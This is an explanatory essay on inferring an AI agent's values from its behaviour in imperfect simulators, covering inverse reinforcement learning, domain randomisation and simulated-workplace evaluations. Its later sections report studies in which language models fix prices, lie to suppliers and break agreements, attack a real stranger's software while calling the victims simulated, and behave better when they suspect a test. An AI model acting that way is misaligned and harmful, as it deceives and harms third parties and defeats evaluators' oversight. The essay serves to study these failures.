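Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which makes 50,000 numbers in a grid with 100 squares and five actions. This difference explains much of the disagreement, because an observer who knows less about a reward to begin with can be wrong about it in more ways.

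Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling a reward counts as a large change by that measure, even though an optimal agent would make the same choices. The measure also places a very small reward close to its exact opposite, although the two favour opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate further object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely the case. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They add that some environments could amplify even a small error in the reward, so their result doesn't limit how badly an agent trained on the inferred reward might behave in a new environment.

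A result in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also points to gradual improvement, though for rewards learned from people's comparisons rather than from an agent's behaviour. One part of the error shrinks with the square root of the error in beliefs about the hidden state of the world, so reducing the belief error to a quarter roughly halves that part.

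### An ordinary simulator with modest errors

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but an engineer might accept good evidence without one. How much a modest error matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the simulator overstates the probability of x by $\delta$, and the rewards at x and y differ by $W$. The action's average reward in reality then differs from its simulated value by $\delta W$. The preferred choice can change only if $\delta W$ is more than the action's lead over the alternative, which is 0.2 in the example. The table shows rewards that fit the simulated behaviour but favour the alternative in reality.

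| Real probability of x | Reward at x | Reward at y | Average in the simulator | Average in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.89 | 3 | −18 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.899 | 21 | −180 | 0.9 | 0.699 |

The smaller the simulator's error, the more extreme the rewards have to be to change the agent's choice. If engineers have good reason to think no two outcomes of an action differ by more than 10 points, they can expect an error of 0.01 to change the action's average reward by at most 0.1 and leave the choice the same. For everyday tradeoffs, such as a minute's delay against a little battery power, the theorem therefore gives little reason to distrust an otherwise accurate simulator.

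The sceptical view gives more reason to distrust behaviour as evidence of values when an outcome is rare and severe. An agent whose reward pays 0.9 at both x and y doesn't mind y, while the agent in the last row treats it as a disaster. In the simulator they make the same choice with the same margin. If both learn that y is 0.1 percentage points more likely than in the simulator, only the second one stops. Safety tests often try to find out how an agent weighs a rare disaster, so the sceptics' counterexamples don't seem contrived on that question.

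Engineers could still narrow the possibilities by offering the agent other gambles on the same outcomes, if they assume that each outcome has a fixed worth. They could also use inference methods designed to tolerate errors in the dynamics, as Skalse and Abate recommend.

### Agents that may not pursue a fixed reward

All these theorems assume that the agent has a true reward $R^*$. That is already a simplification for people, and a trained agent may have no such reward. A delivery robot, for example, may simply have learned to take the shortest path.

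Inverse reinforcement learning would still return a reward for that robot, as it would for a bottle cap. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that any policy that gives every action positive probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward, so the method always finds a match.

The difficulty is greater if the observer doesn't know how the agent's reward turns into behaviour. An agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning the reward and the behavioural model together from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that favouring the simplest combined explanation always allows degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but explain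 it badly.

Designers who know the training reward and the simulator's dynamics can explain why a robot, such as the delivery robot, took a bad route. But they can't tell from its behaviour whether it is pursuing the training reward, pursuing a redistributed version of that reward or following a fixed habit, because all three can lead to the same choices until the odds change.

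## Whether varying the simulator separates values from errors

The sceptics' rewards A and B lead to the same behaviour in one simulator but to different behaviour when the odds change. An observer who could change the odds might therefore tell them apart, even without knowing the real odds. Engineers already vary their simulators during training, hoping to stop an agent from depending on one simulator's mistakes, and this changes the agent's tradeoffs. They also vary simulators during testing to try to measure those tradeoffs, by checking which of the agent's choices stay the same when the simulator changes.

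### Training in many simulators at once

In domain randomisation, engineers change the simulator's settings at random between training episodes. Early work applied this to images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world might look to the network like one more variation.

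Later that year Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did the same with physics. They trained a robot arm to push a puck while varying 95 settings, including masses, friction and the time between actions. If $\rho$ is the designers' distribution over settings $\mu$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\left[J_{T_\mu}(\pi)\right],$$

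the policy's average score across all the simulators.

Suppose the delivery robot trains with a bump rate drawn evenly from 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, and can't observe which one applies. The mean is about 0.167, so the short route is worth $8 - 20 \times 0.167 = 4.67$ points. The long route is worth 5, so the robot takes it, which is the right choice for the real hospital.

But the score depends on the bump rate only through its mean. The robot behaves as if it had trained in a single simulator with a rate of 0.167, so randomisation has replaced one assumed risk with another. If the designers keep the same three rates but draw 0.05 half the time, the mean falls to 0.1375, the short route is worth 5.25 and the robot switches to it, even though the reward is unchanged.

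The choice of spread also affects what an observer infers. With an even draw, the robot accepts a detour of up to 3.3 minutes to avoid a busy corridor. An observer in the hospital divides this by the real bump rate of 0.30 and infers a bump penalty of 11. That is closer to the true 20 than the 3.3 inferred for the robot trained at 0.05, but still too low. In a quiet building with a real rate of 0.05, an observer would infer a penalty of 67 for the same robot.

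Designers can use data to choose how widely to vary the simulator's settings. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves, for a simple class of control problems, that randomisation uses data efficiently if designers draw settings from the range consistent with the data. In the hospital, 3 bumps in 10 trips would give a range of about 0.07 to 0.65 for the chance of a bump, with a midpoint of 0.36. With 30 bumps in 100 trips, the range would be 0.21 to 0.40 and the midpoint 0.31. A robot trained on the first range would be somewhat too cautious, and data from more trips would correct this.

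Some teams have the training program widen the range of each simulator parameter once the policy performs well enough within it. *Physical AI* describes this as a kind of curriculum. With this method, two robots with the same reward could end up with different tradeoffs because one learned faster.

### The same reward at different speeds

The clearest evidence that the spread shapes a tradeoff comes from drone racing. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained several controllers with one reward, which pays for progress towards the next gate and subtracts a little for spinning and 10 points for a crash. They varied the drone's physical parameters by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30% around measured values, then flew each controller three times for 12 seconds. These are the results for the larger of their two drones:

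| Randomisation | Simulated score | Simulated crash rate | Real average speed | Gates passed in a real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 2.0% | 7.3 m/s | 8–13 |
| 10% | 93 | 1.5% | 8.7 m/s | 46–47 |
| 20% | 88 | 0.3% | 8.1 m/s | 48–49 |
| 30% | 74 | 0.1% | 7.0 m/s | 41–42 |

Without randomisation, the drone failed on the real course. Beyond 10%, more randomisation made it slower.

An observer who knew nothing about the training would probably say that the 30% drone cared more about safety. In the simulator, it gives up about 25 points per flight compared with the 0% drone, and its crash rate falls by 1.9 percentage points. If it were flying as well as it could there, a crash would have to lose it more than 1,300 points. The designers set the penalty at 10. (Ferede and colleagues didn't infer rewards, so this figure is calculated from their averages.)

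Walking robots show a similar pattern. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's forward speed was off by 0.20 metres per second with moderate randomisation, 0.27 with wide and 0.35 with narrow. The paper attributes the loss from very wide ranges to conservative behaviour. *Physical AI* adds that such ranges can make a policy cautious without fixing the failures engineers see in deployment. Wide ranges don't always make an agent cautious, though. In *MonoRace* (2026), a drone trained with very strong randomisation still flew faster than human champions.

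### Average, worst case or best case

Designers also choose how to combine results from the simulators. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization*, Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three rules for a simulated controller that pushes a T-shaped block into place. The controller tries each candidate movement in up to 64 versions of the physics, then ranks the movements by their average, worst or best result.

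Ranking by the worst result generally did worst, and the controller often stalled. Ranking by the best result did best or nearly so. Esteban and colleagues suggest that useful pushes are rare and work in only some versions of the physics, so ranking by the worst result hides them. They call the work extremely preliminary. It covers one task, and the controller plans its movements instead of learning a policy.

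Applied to the delivery robot's three bump rates, the rules give different routes for the same reward:

| Rule | Bump rate that decides | Value of the short route | Route taken | Bump price above which the robot takes the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.167 | 4.67 | Long | 18 |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 2 | Long | 10 |
| Best case | 0.05 | 7 | Short | 60 |

So to infer a reward from an agent trained in a randomised simulator, an observer needs to know the range of settings, how often each one came up, and the rule for combining them.

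An agent with a memory can adapt to the simulator it is in, rather than act on the average of them all. Peng and colleagues gave their policy a memory of past states and actions so that it could work out how the puck was behaving and adjust. A delivery robot that learned its building's bump rate could likewise take the short route when the rate was 0.05 and the long one when it was 0.30. Not counting the bumps it needs to learn the rate, it would average 5.67 points across the three simulators, compared with 5 for always taking the long route.

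Engineers can't assume that a policy will use information about the system it controls. Ferede and colleagues gave their controllers recent states and actions, and even the drone's true physical parameters, and saw no clear improvement.

### When varying the test can work

Two delivery robots trained with different mistakes can both accept a detour of up to one minute to avoid a busy corridor. One was trained with the right bump penalty, 20, but a simulator error set the bump rate to 0.05. The other was trained with the right rate, 0.30, but a bad reward set the penalty to only 3.3. The penalty multiplied by the rate is about 1 in both cases, so the robots accept the same detour.

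If neither robot responds to the bump rate, they behave identically however a safety team changes that rate in the simulator, so the team can't use those changes to tell which fault caused the behaviour.

Now suppose that both robots compare routes using a bump rate that they receive as an input. In a simulator with a rate of 0.30, the first accepts a detour of 6 minutes and the second still accepts only 1 minute, so one change of simulator is enough to tell them apart. Varying the simulator during testing can therefore separate values from errors, but only if the agent's behaviour responds to whatever the engineers vary.

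The theory of inferring rewards from several worlds builds this response in. It assumes that an expert acts optimally in each world, apart from some deliberate variety in its choices. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula for every reward that explains one expert's policy $\pi$ under dynamics $T$:

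$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on variety, and $v$ can assign any number to each state. One expert therefore leaves as many free numbers as there are states. A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics must satisfy its own version of the formula, so only rewards that fit both remain.

Rolland and colleagues prove that two worlds are enough for the observer to recover the reward, up to an added constant, exactly when a particular matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The matrix has one row of blocks for each action $a$, with $I - \gamma_1 T^1_a$ for the first world on the left and $I - \gamma_2 T^2_a$ for the second on the right.

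The earlier outcomes x and y show the idea on a small scale. Suppose the observer can tell from how often the agent picks an action that it is worth 0.9 on average in a simulator where x has probability 0.9, and 0.5 in one where x has probability 0.5. If each outcome has a fixed worth, then

$$0.9\,r_x + 0.1\,r_y = 0.9, \qquad 0.5\,r_x + 0.5\,r_y = 0.5.$$

The only solution is $r_x = 1$ and $r_y = 0$, which is reward A. Neither simulator needs to match reality.

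Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of worlds is enough to fully recover the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather does. In a hospital, the times of shift changes would be such a variable. But an observer may not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues also observed experts in a grid world under different wind patterns. The reward inferred from four experts still wasn't unique, but it produced the best behaviour under new winds, and adding more experts didn't help.

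### Simulators that are too similar

The rank condition can hold even when a small measurement error would reverse the preference the observer infers. Suppose the second simulator gives x a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.5. The two equations still have one solution, so the observer can recover reward A from perfect measurements. But if the observer measures the action's worth in the second simulator as 0.91 instead of 0.89, the solution becomes $r_x = 0.8$ and $r_y = 1.8$, and the agent seems to prefer y. With the original pair of simulators, the same error of 0.02 gives $r_x = 0.995$ and $r_y = 0.045$, which is nearly right.

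Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a more extreme case. An agent moves between two states and earns a point whenever it is in the second. In one world, its actions don't affect where it goes. In another, one action in one state has a slight effect. That is enough to meet the rank condition, but because actions hardly matter, behaviour in both worlds is almost random, and the true reward with its sign flipped explains that behaviour almost as well as the true reward does.

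In a third world, the agent can choose whether to stay in the second state. With their settings, an agent would leave about 64% of the time if trained on the flipped reward and about 34% of the time if trained on the true reward.

They propose measuring how different two worlds are by an angle, $\theta$, between the sets of reward changes that each world leaves invisible. If the inferred reward explains both experts to within $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss in any new world is at most a constant times

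$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the limit. In the experiment, two experts crossed a grid, each with wind from a different direction. The stronger the wind, the larger the angle and the better the inferred reward worked in new conditions. The constant can be very large, so the formula is more useful for comparing pairs of simulators than for certifying one.

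Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic. They argue that one expert is enough for rewards that depend only on the state, if a matrix built from the dynamics has rank $|S| - 1$. They prove that large random worlds almost always meet this condition, and blame poor results in practice on unstable training.

Their condition appears too weak to guarantee transfer by itself. The example with outcomes x and y meets the condition if both outcomes lead to the same final state, and rewards A and B still conflict in that case. Real buildings also differ from random worlds, in which any room may lead to any other.

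### Choosing which simulators to use

A safety team can learn more about a robot's values by choosing which bump rates to simulate. Suppose a robot always takes the better route for the bump rate it is given. If it takes the short route at 0.05 and the long one at 0.30, the penalty it assigns to each bump is between 10 and 60. If it takes the short route at 0.14 and the long one at 0.16, the penalty is between 18.75 and 21.4. The second pair gives a much narrower range, but the team needs a rough estimate of the penalty to choose those rates.

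*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, turns this into a method. The observer first watches the expert in each available world in turn, to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, the observer picks the world $P$ with the highest score

$$g(P) = \max_{u} \frac{u^\top H_P\, u}{u^\top H\, u}.$$

Each $u$ is a possible change to the reward. $H_P$ measures how strongly that change would alter behaviour in world $P$, and $H$ adds up the same quantity over the worlds already watched. A high score means that $P$ would reveal something the earlier worlds mostly hid. (The experiments use a closely related score.)

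In one experiment, the observer could choose among 100 small mazes with the same goals but different walls. When it chose actively from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy it reached with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The full method, with its initial round, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The observer often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An expert that wanders evenly around such a maze shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

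In another experiment, the researchers tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 unseen worlds. When some pairs of the original ten worlds differed more than others, the worst loss was 0.13 with active choice, 0.20 with the worlds taken in turn and 0.24 with only one world. When all pairs differed about equally, active choice hardly helped, but using several worlds still cut the worst loss from 0.18 to 0.03.

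These worlds have at most 49 states, and the experts are optimal by construction. The paper also proves that if no available world reveals some part of the reward, further demonstrations in those worlds can't remove the resulting error.

### Retraining the agent or moving it

Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs experts who optimise separately in each world, or one expert who adapts as the world changes. Most trained agents don't adapt to new worlds after deployment. Engineers could retrain the agent in each simulator, but they would then be observing several agents instead of one.

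Take a robot with a bump penalty of 20 and an original simulated bump rate of 0.05, and test it at 0.05 and 0.30:

| What engineers do | Route at 0.05 | Route at 0.30 | Inferred bump price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the fixed policy | Short | Short | Below 10 |
| Retrain in each simulator | Short | Long | Between 10 and 60 |
| Use one policy that adapts to the bump rate | Short | Long | Between 10 and 60 |

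Moving the fixed policy gives the wrong weight for a bump, as it did in the real hospital. Retraining gives a range that includes the right weight, but this is the penalty in the training code, which the designers could have looked up. Retraining is also weak evidence about the robot they plan to deploy, which may have learned a different disposition from the retrained copies. The last row is the only one where comparing the two simulators shows how the deployed agent itself weighs a bump. This kind of test therefore works best for agents that have memory or that plan using current information.

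### Errors that all the simulators share

Engineers usually compare simulators by running the same policy in each and checking whether it succeeds or fails. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran lane-keeping systems in three driving simulators. On one road, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in the other two. On average, only 47% of the failures they found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the other two. Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70%.

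That is good evidence that many apparent faults come from one simulator. If a car looks reckless in only one of the three simulators, engineers should check that simulator before blaming the reward. But Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three is a true defect, and they didn't check this on a real road. How well the simulators agreed also depended on the driving system. When the researchers searched for failures with one pair of simulators, 99% of the failures held in all three for one driving system, but only 25% did for another.

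Results from different simulators can agree because the simulators share inputs. *RFW-W* (2026) dropped 2,257 virtual objects in four physics engines, which all gave the same pass-or-fail result for 81% of them. The engines all used the same estimated physical properties and collision shapes, so an object whose mass is overestimated is too heavy in all four. *UniLab* (2026) moved walking and acrobatic policies between two engines and found that success barely changed, except on a shuttle run. Neither comparison shows whether the engines are right.

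Simulated people can share an error too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models playing customers with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people, and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. Comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed this. Similarly, if nurses step aside too promptly in every one of a set of crowd simulators, comparing those simulators with one another would not reveal the error.

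Swapping one simulated customer for another reveals some errors. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that this alone changed an agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. In *GAUGE* (2026), simulated customers were satisfied although the agent had failed at a rate of 44% with one model and 67% with another. Results from both models support the conclusion that satisfaction is a poor guide to success, but an observer trying to infer a tradeoff also needs the size of the effect, which differs between the models.

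Randomised training has the same limit, because engineers vary only the settings they think of. If they had randomised the racing car's weight and grip but left out the steering motor's delay, steering reversals would still have had no penalty in any version of the simulator.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies tests whether several imperfect simulators reveal a trained agent's tradeoffs better than one does. The reward-inference experiments use experts optimised for each world, and the cross-simulator tests compare success or failure.

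A direct test would use robots with known faults. Engineers would train some with the wrong bump penalty and others with the wrong bump rate, choosing the errors so that both groups accept the same detours in the original simulator. Half of each group would have a memory and train across many bump rates, so that they could learn to adapt. Separate teams would then build test simulators from separately collected data. Observers who didn't know how each robot was trained would identify its fault and predict which detours it would accept in a mock corridor with volunteers.

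If the observers did better with several simulators than with the best single one, that would justify varying the simulator in safety testing. If the argument above is right, they should succeed with the robots that adapt and fail with the rest. The engineers could then repeat the test with the same error in every simulator, such as nurses who always step aside, to measure how much agreement between simulators misleads the observers.

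## Whether misconduct in a recognised simulation counts as evidence

Unlike a delivery robot among simulated nurses, a language model can sometimes tell that the people around it are fake, and it may then behave differently from how it would among real people. Companies now use language models as agents that send e-mails, place orders and run code, and they often test them in simulated workplaces first. When an agent says that a test is simulated and then cheats, researchers disagree about what the cheating shows. Some think the agent may have recognised that nobody would get hurt. Others reply that agents have also wrongly described real people as simulated.

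A simulated workplace may lack a penalty that the real one has, contain details that reveal that it is simulated, or have simulated people who are easier to please or fool than real ones. These errors are also different from a wrong friction value or bump rate.

### How one model plays the world for another

No programmer can anticipate every e-mail or command an agent might send, so researchers often have a second language model improvise the replies. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe how this works in Petri, an open-source program for testing a model's conduct:

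1. A researcher gives one model, the auditor, a short instruction about the situation to create, such as an agent that finds evidence of fraud in its employer's accounts.
2. The auditor writes the opening instructions and messages for the model under test, the target.
3. When the target asks to open a file, no file exists. The auditor makes up some contents and sends them back as though a computer had read them.
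4. After a set number of turns, a third model reads the transcript and scores the target's conduct.

The auditor's text alone determines how the simulated environment behaves. Memphis, the simulated Cairo, works similarly but uses a file of facts to stay consistent. Without such a file, an auditor can contradict itself or invent a number that no real computer would produce, and a capable target may notice.

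### Misconduct in a simulated vending business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulated workplace in which a language model runs a vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can e-mail one another. According to a talk on the benchmark published by AI Engineer (2026), the designers create incentives for misconduct but don't prompt the models to misbehave.

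In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had joined price-fixing agreements, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and threatened a price war against a rival that broke an agreement. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote.

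Claude Opus 5 followed in July with a record average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how it invented supplier bids, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements with competitors.

Some of this conduct was profitable because of how the simulated world worked. The Ukrainian article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an episode from the Opus 5 test in which three models were buying water at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then dropped its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The models could complain to a simulated management, which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act, but it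 never acted.

Andon Labs says that customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents per passing customer. A machine that undercuts the others by one cent and takes every customer earns 64 cents, almost three times as much. Real tourists might not notice a one-cent difference. If only 40% of them chose the cheaper machine, it would earn about 26 cents, a gain of less than a fifth. An observer who had real tourists in mind would think that the model had broken its word for very little gain.

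### The case for discounting it

People bluff at poker without being liars, and a model that takes its suppliers for characters in a game may be doing much the same. Suppose an agent gains $g$ points from a lie, counts harm to a real person as a loss of $c$ points, and gives probability $q$ to the supplier being real. If it weighs these up, it lies when

$$g > qc.$$

With $g = 10$ and $q = 0.05$, the lie is consistent with any $c$ below 200. An observer who assumed the agent believed the supplier was a real person would conclude that $c$ was below 10. The calculation is the same as the delivery robot's, except that the chance that the person is real replaces the chance of a bump.

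The models' reasoning gives this argument some support. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Andon Labs says the model's excuses often came from a greater awareness of the simulation. Opus 4.8 looked for the simulation's rules. It asked itself whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided the rules didn't forbid collusion, and went ahead. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, says Andon Labs was not particularly worried by similar conduct from an earlier model, Opus 4.6, because the setting was simulated.

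The instructions for the tests of Claude Mythos Preview also put pressure on agents by threatening to shut down those that earned too little, according to the online notes *Andon Labs*. An agent that cheated under that threat might not cheat without it.

But the same posts contain evidence that the model's belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain its behaviour. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later proposed a price agreement. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If it had thought that nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, rather than misconduct that does the most harm.

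When Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, it usually seemed to fear a penalty, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave ethical reasons. If this reasoning is a fair guide, Opus 4.8's honesty depends on which penalties the simulator includes, and a simulator with the wrong ones will make it look more or less honest than it is. This matters even if every model knew it was playing a game, because a company could deploy Opus 4.8 in a real market where nobody enforced the rules, and the penalty would be missing there too.

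### The real shops

Andon Labs also runs real businesses with language models. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. A second phase added machines in New York and London. The business did better, but Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. By August 2025, seven real machines were in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

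In 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Ryan, writing for RetailWire, says that an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a budget of $100,000 and chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told PYMNTS, in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, that models behave "very differently in real life compared to in simulation". That is a reason to discount the simulated misconduct, but the real and simulated shops are not closely comparable. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 formed the simulated cartels, while the real shops described here ran on Sonnet models. A shop with no rival machine beside it also offers little chance to fix prices. Most customers of the office machines worked for AI companies, so they may have treated the shopkeeper as an experiment.

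The real shops also lack some penalties. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs itself employs Luna's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. This protection is sensible, but it means even a reckless decision by Luna couldn't cost them their wages.

Luna has at least described its situation as real, writing in *On Running a Real Business* that Andon Labs could have given it a simulation but instead gave it "real employees, real consequences". Yet according to Claw Times, it didn't tell job applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because disclosing this might put good applicants off. Keeping quiet is less serious than inventing quotes, and one case from a different model can't show whether Fable 5 would lie to a real supplier.

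### When a model called real people simulated

An accident in July 2026 provides a stronger reply to the argument for discounting misconduct in a recognised simulation. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access when the model left the exercise and tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project, using fake accounts to put pressure on them. In its reasoning, the model described the real people it was targeting as simulated parts of the exercise.

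Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 statements that implied or stated outright that the stranger was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With each version, they either let the model continue the task, with another model making up the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the stranger. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added evidence, without internet access.

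On average, about four additions were enough for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its conduct didn't change. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. (The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.)

The additions raised the model's reported $q$ in the earlier formula, but it kept attacking. So either it gave harm to a person less weight than finishing the task, or its conduct didn't depend on the belief it reported. Neither explanation fits the idea that it attacked only because it thought nobody was there.

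An instruction worked much better than evidence. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying, and with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When models were asked only whether the stranger was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the model never raised the question of harm, so it didn't excuse the attack by writing that the victim was simulated.

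The researchers also listed 15 kinds of argument from the models that they judged clearly invalid, all of which favoured the conclusion that the stranger was simulated. The most common was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task. They have no access to the training process, so this remains a hypothesis.

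If they are right, correcting for $q$ is a mistake. An agent might count harm to a real person as a loss of 100 points and still lie to gain 10, as long as it can convince itself that $q$ is only 0.05 whenever a lie would help, so its concern for people would protect nobody. The argument for discounting assumes that the agent gets the belief from the simulator, but the incident suggests that an agent can supply the belief itself.

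### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Each gave a model a target it was allowed to attack and an opportunity to attack an outsider instead. They ran the set two to five times for each of eight models and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver the attack | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason given for stopping, when it did |
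|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
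| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The model that attacked most often rarely described its tool results as made up. It sometimes described the websites it reached as simulated, but more often as real. Recognising the simulation therefore doesn't seem necessary for this kind of misconduct.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their reasoning suggests a difference in scruples that the scores don't show. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles, so it might attack in a setting where attacking was easier.

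The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of a failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. They add that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. The figure doesn't show how often misconduct accompanied these statements.

This recommendation is in some tension with the researchers' own practice. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The two are compatible if misconduct in a recognised simulation shows that something is wrong without showing how often the misconduct would happen in reality. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of the rate.

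The investigation is also limited to cybersecurity exercises, where parts of the world are often simulated, so a model has more reason to suspect a simulation there than in an ordinary office. The researchers relied heavily on the models' written accounts of their reasoning, which may be incomplete. Apart from the original incident, all their evidence comes from simulations.

### Why the bias runs both ways

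A model may also recognise a simulation as a test of its conduct, and that could make it behave better than it would in reality. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of the runs. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether those models have better priorities or are just better at spotting a test.

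To see how the two effects combine, add a second term to the formula. If an agent gives probability $s$ to being in a test of its conduct and counts failing one as a loss of $m$ points, it lies when

$$g > qc + sm.$$

Two hypothetical agents would each gain 10 points by lying and lose 20 by failing a test. One counts harm to a real person as a loss of 100 points and the other as a loss of 5.

| What the agent takes its surroundings to be | $q$ | $s$ | Agent with $c = 100$ | Agent with $c = 5$ |
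|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real business | 1 | 0 | Honest | Lies |
| Business game | 0.05 | 0 | Lies | Lies |
| Test of its conduct | 0.05 | 0.5 | Honest | Honest |

The two agents behave differently only when they believe the situation is real. Both will seem dishonest in the business game and safe in an obvious test of conduct, so more trials of either kind won't help a tester tell them apart.

Opus 5.5 may be an example. It never tried to deliver the attack in the institute's exercises, but in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that it made up price histories and misled simulated suppliers about agreed terms. The model may have behaved differently because a security exercise with a tempting victim looks like a test of conduct, while a year of selling drinks looks like a game. It could equally be that the model treats lying in a negotiation as much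 less serious than attacking a stranger's software, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

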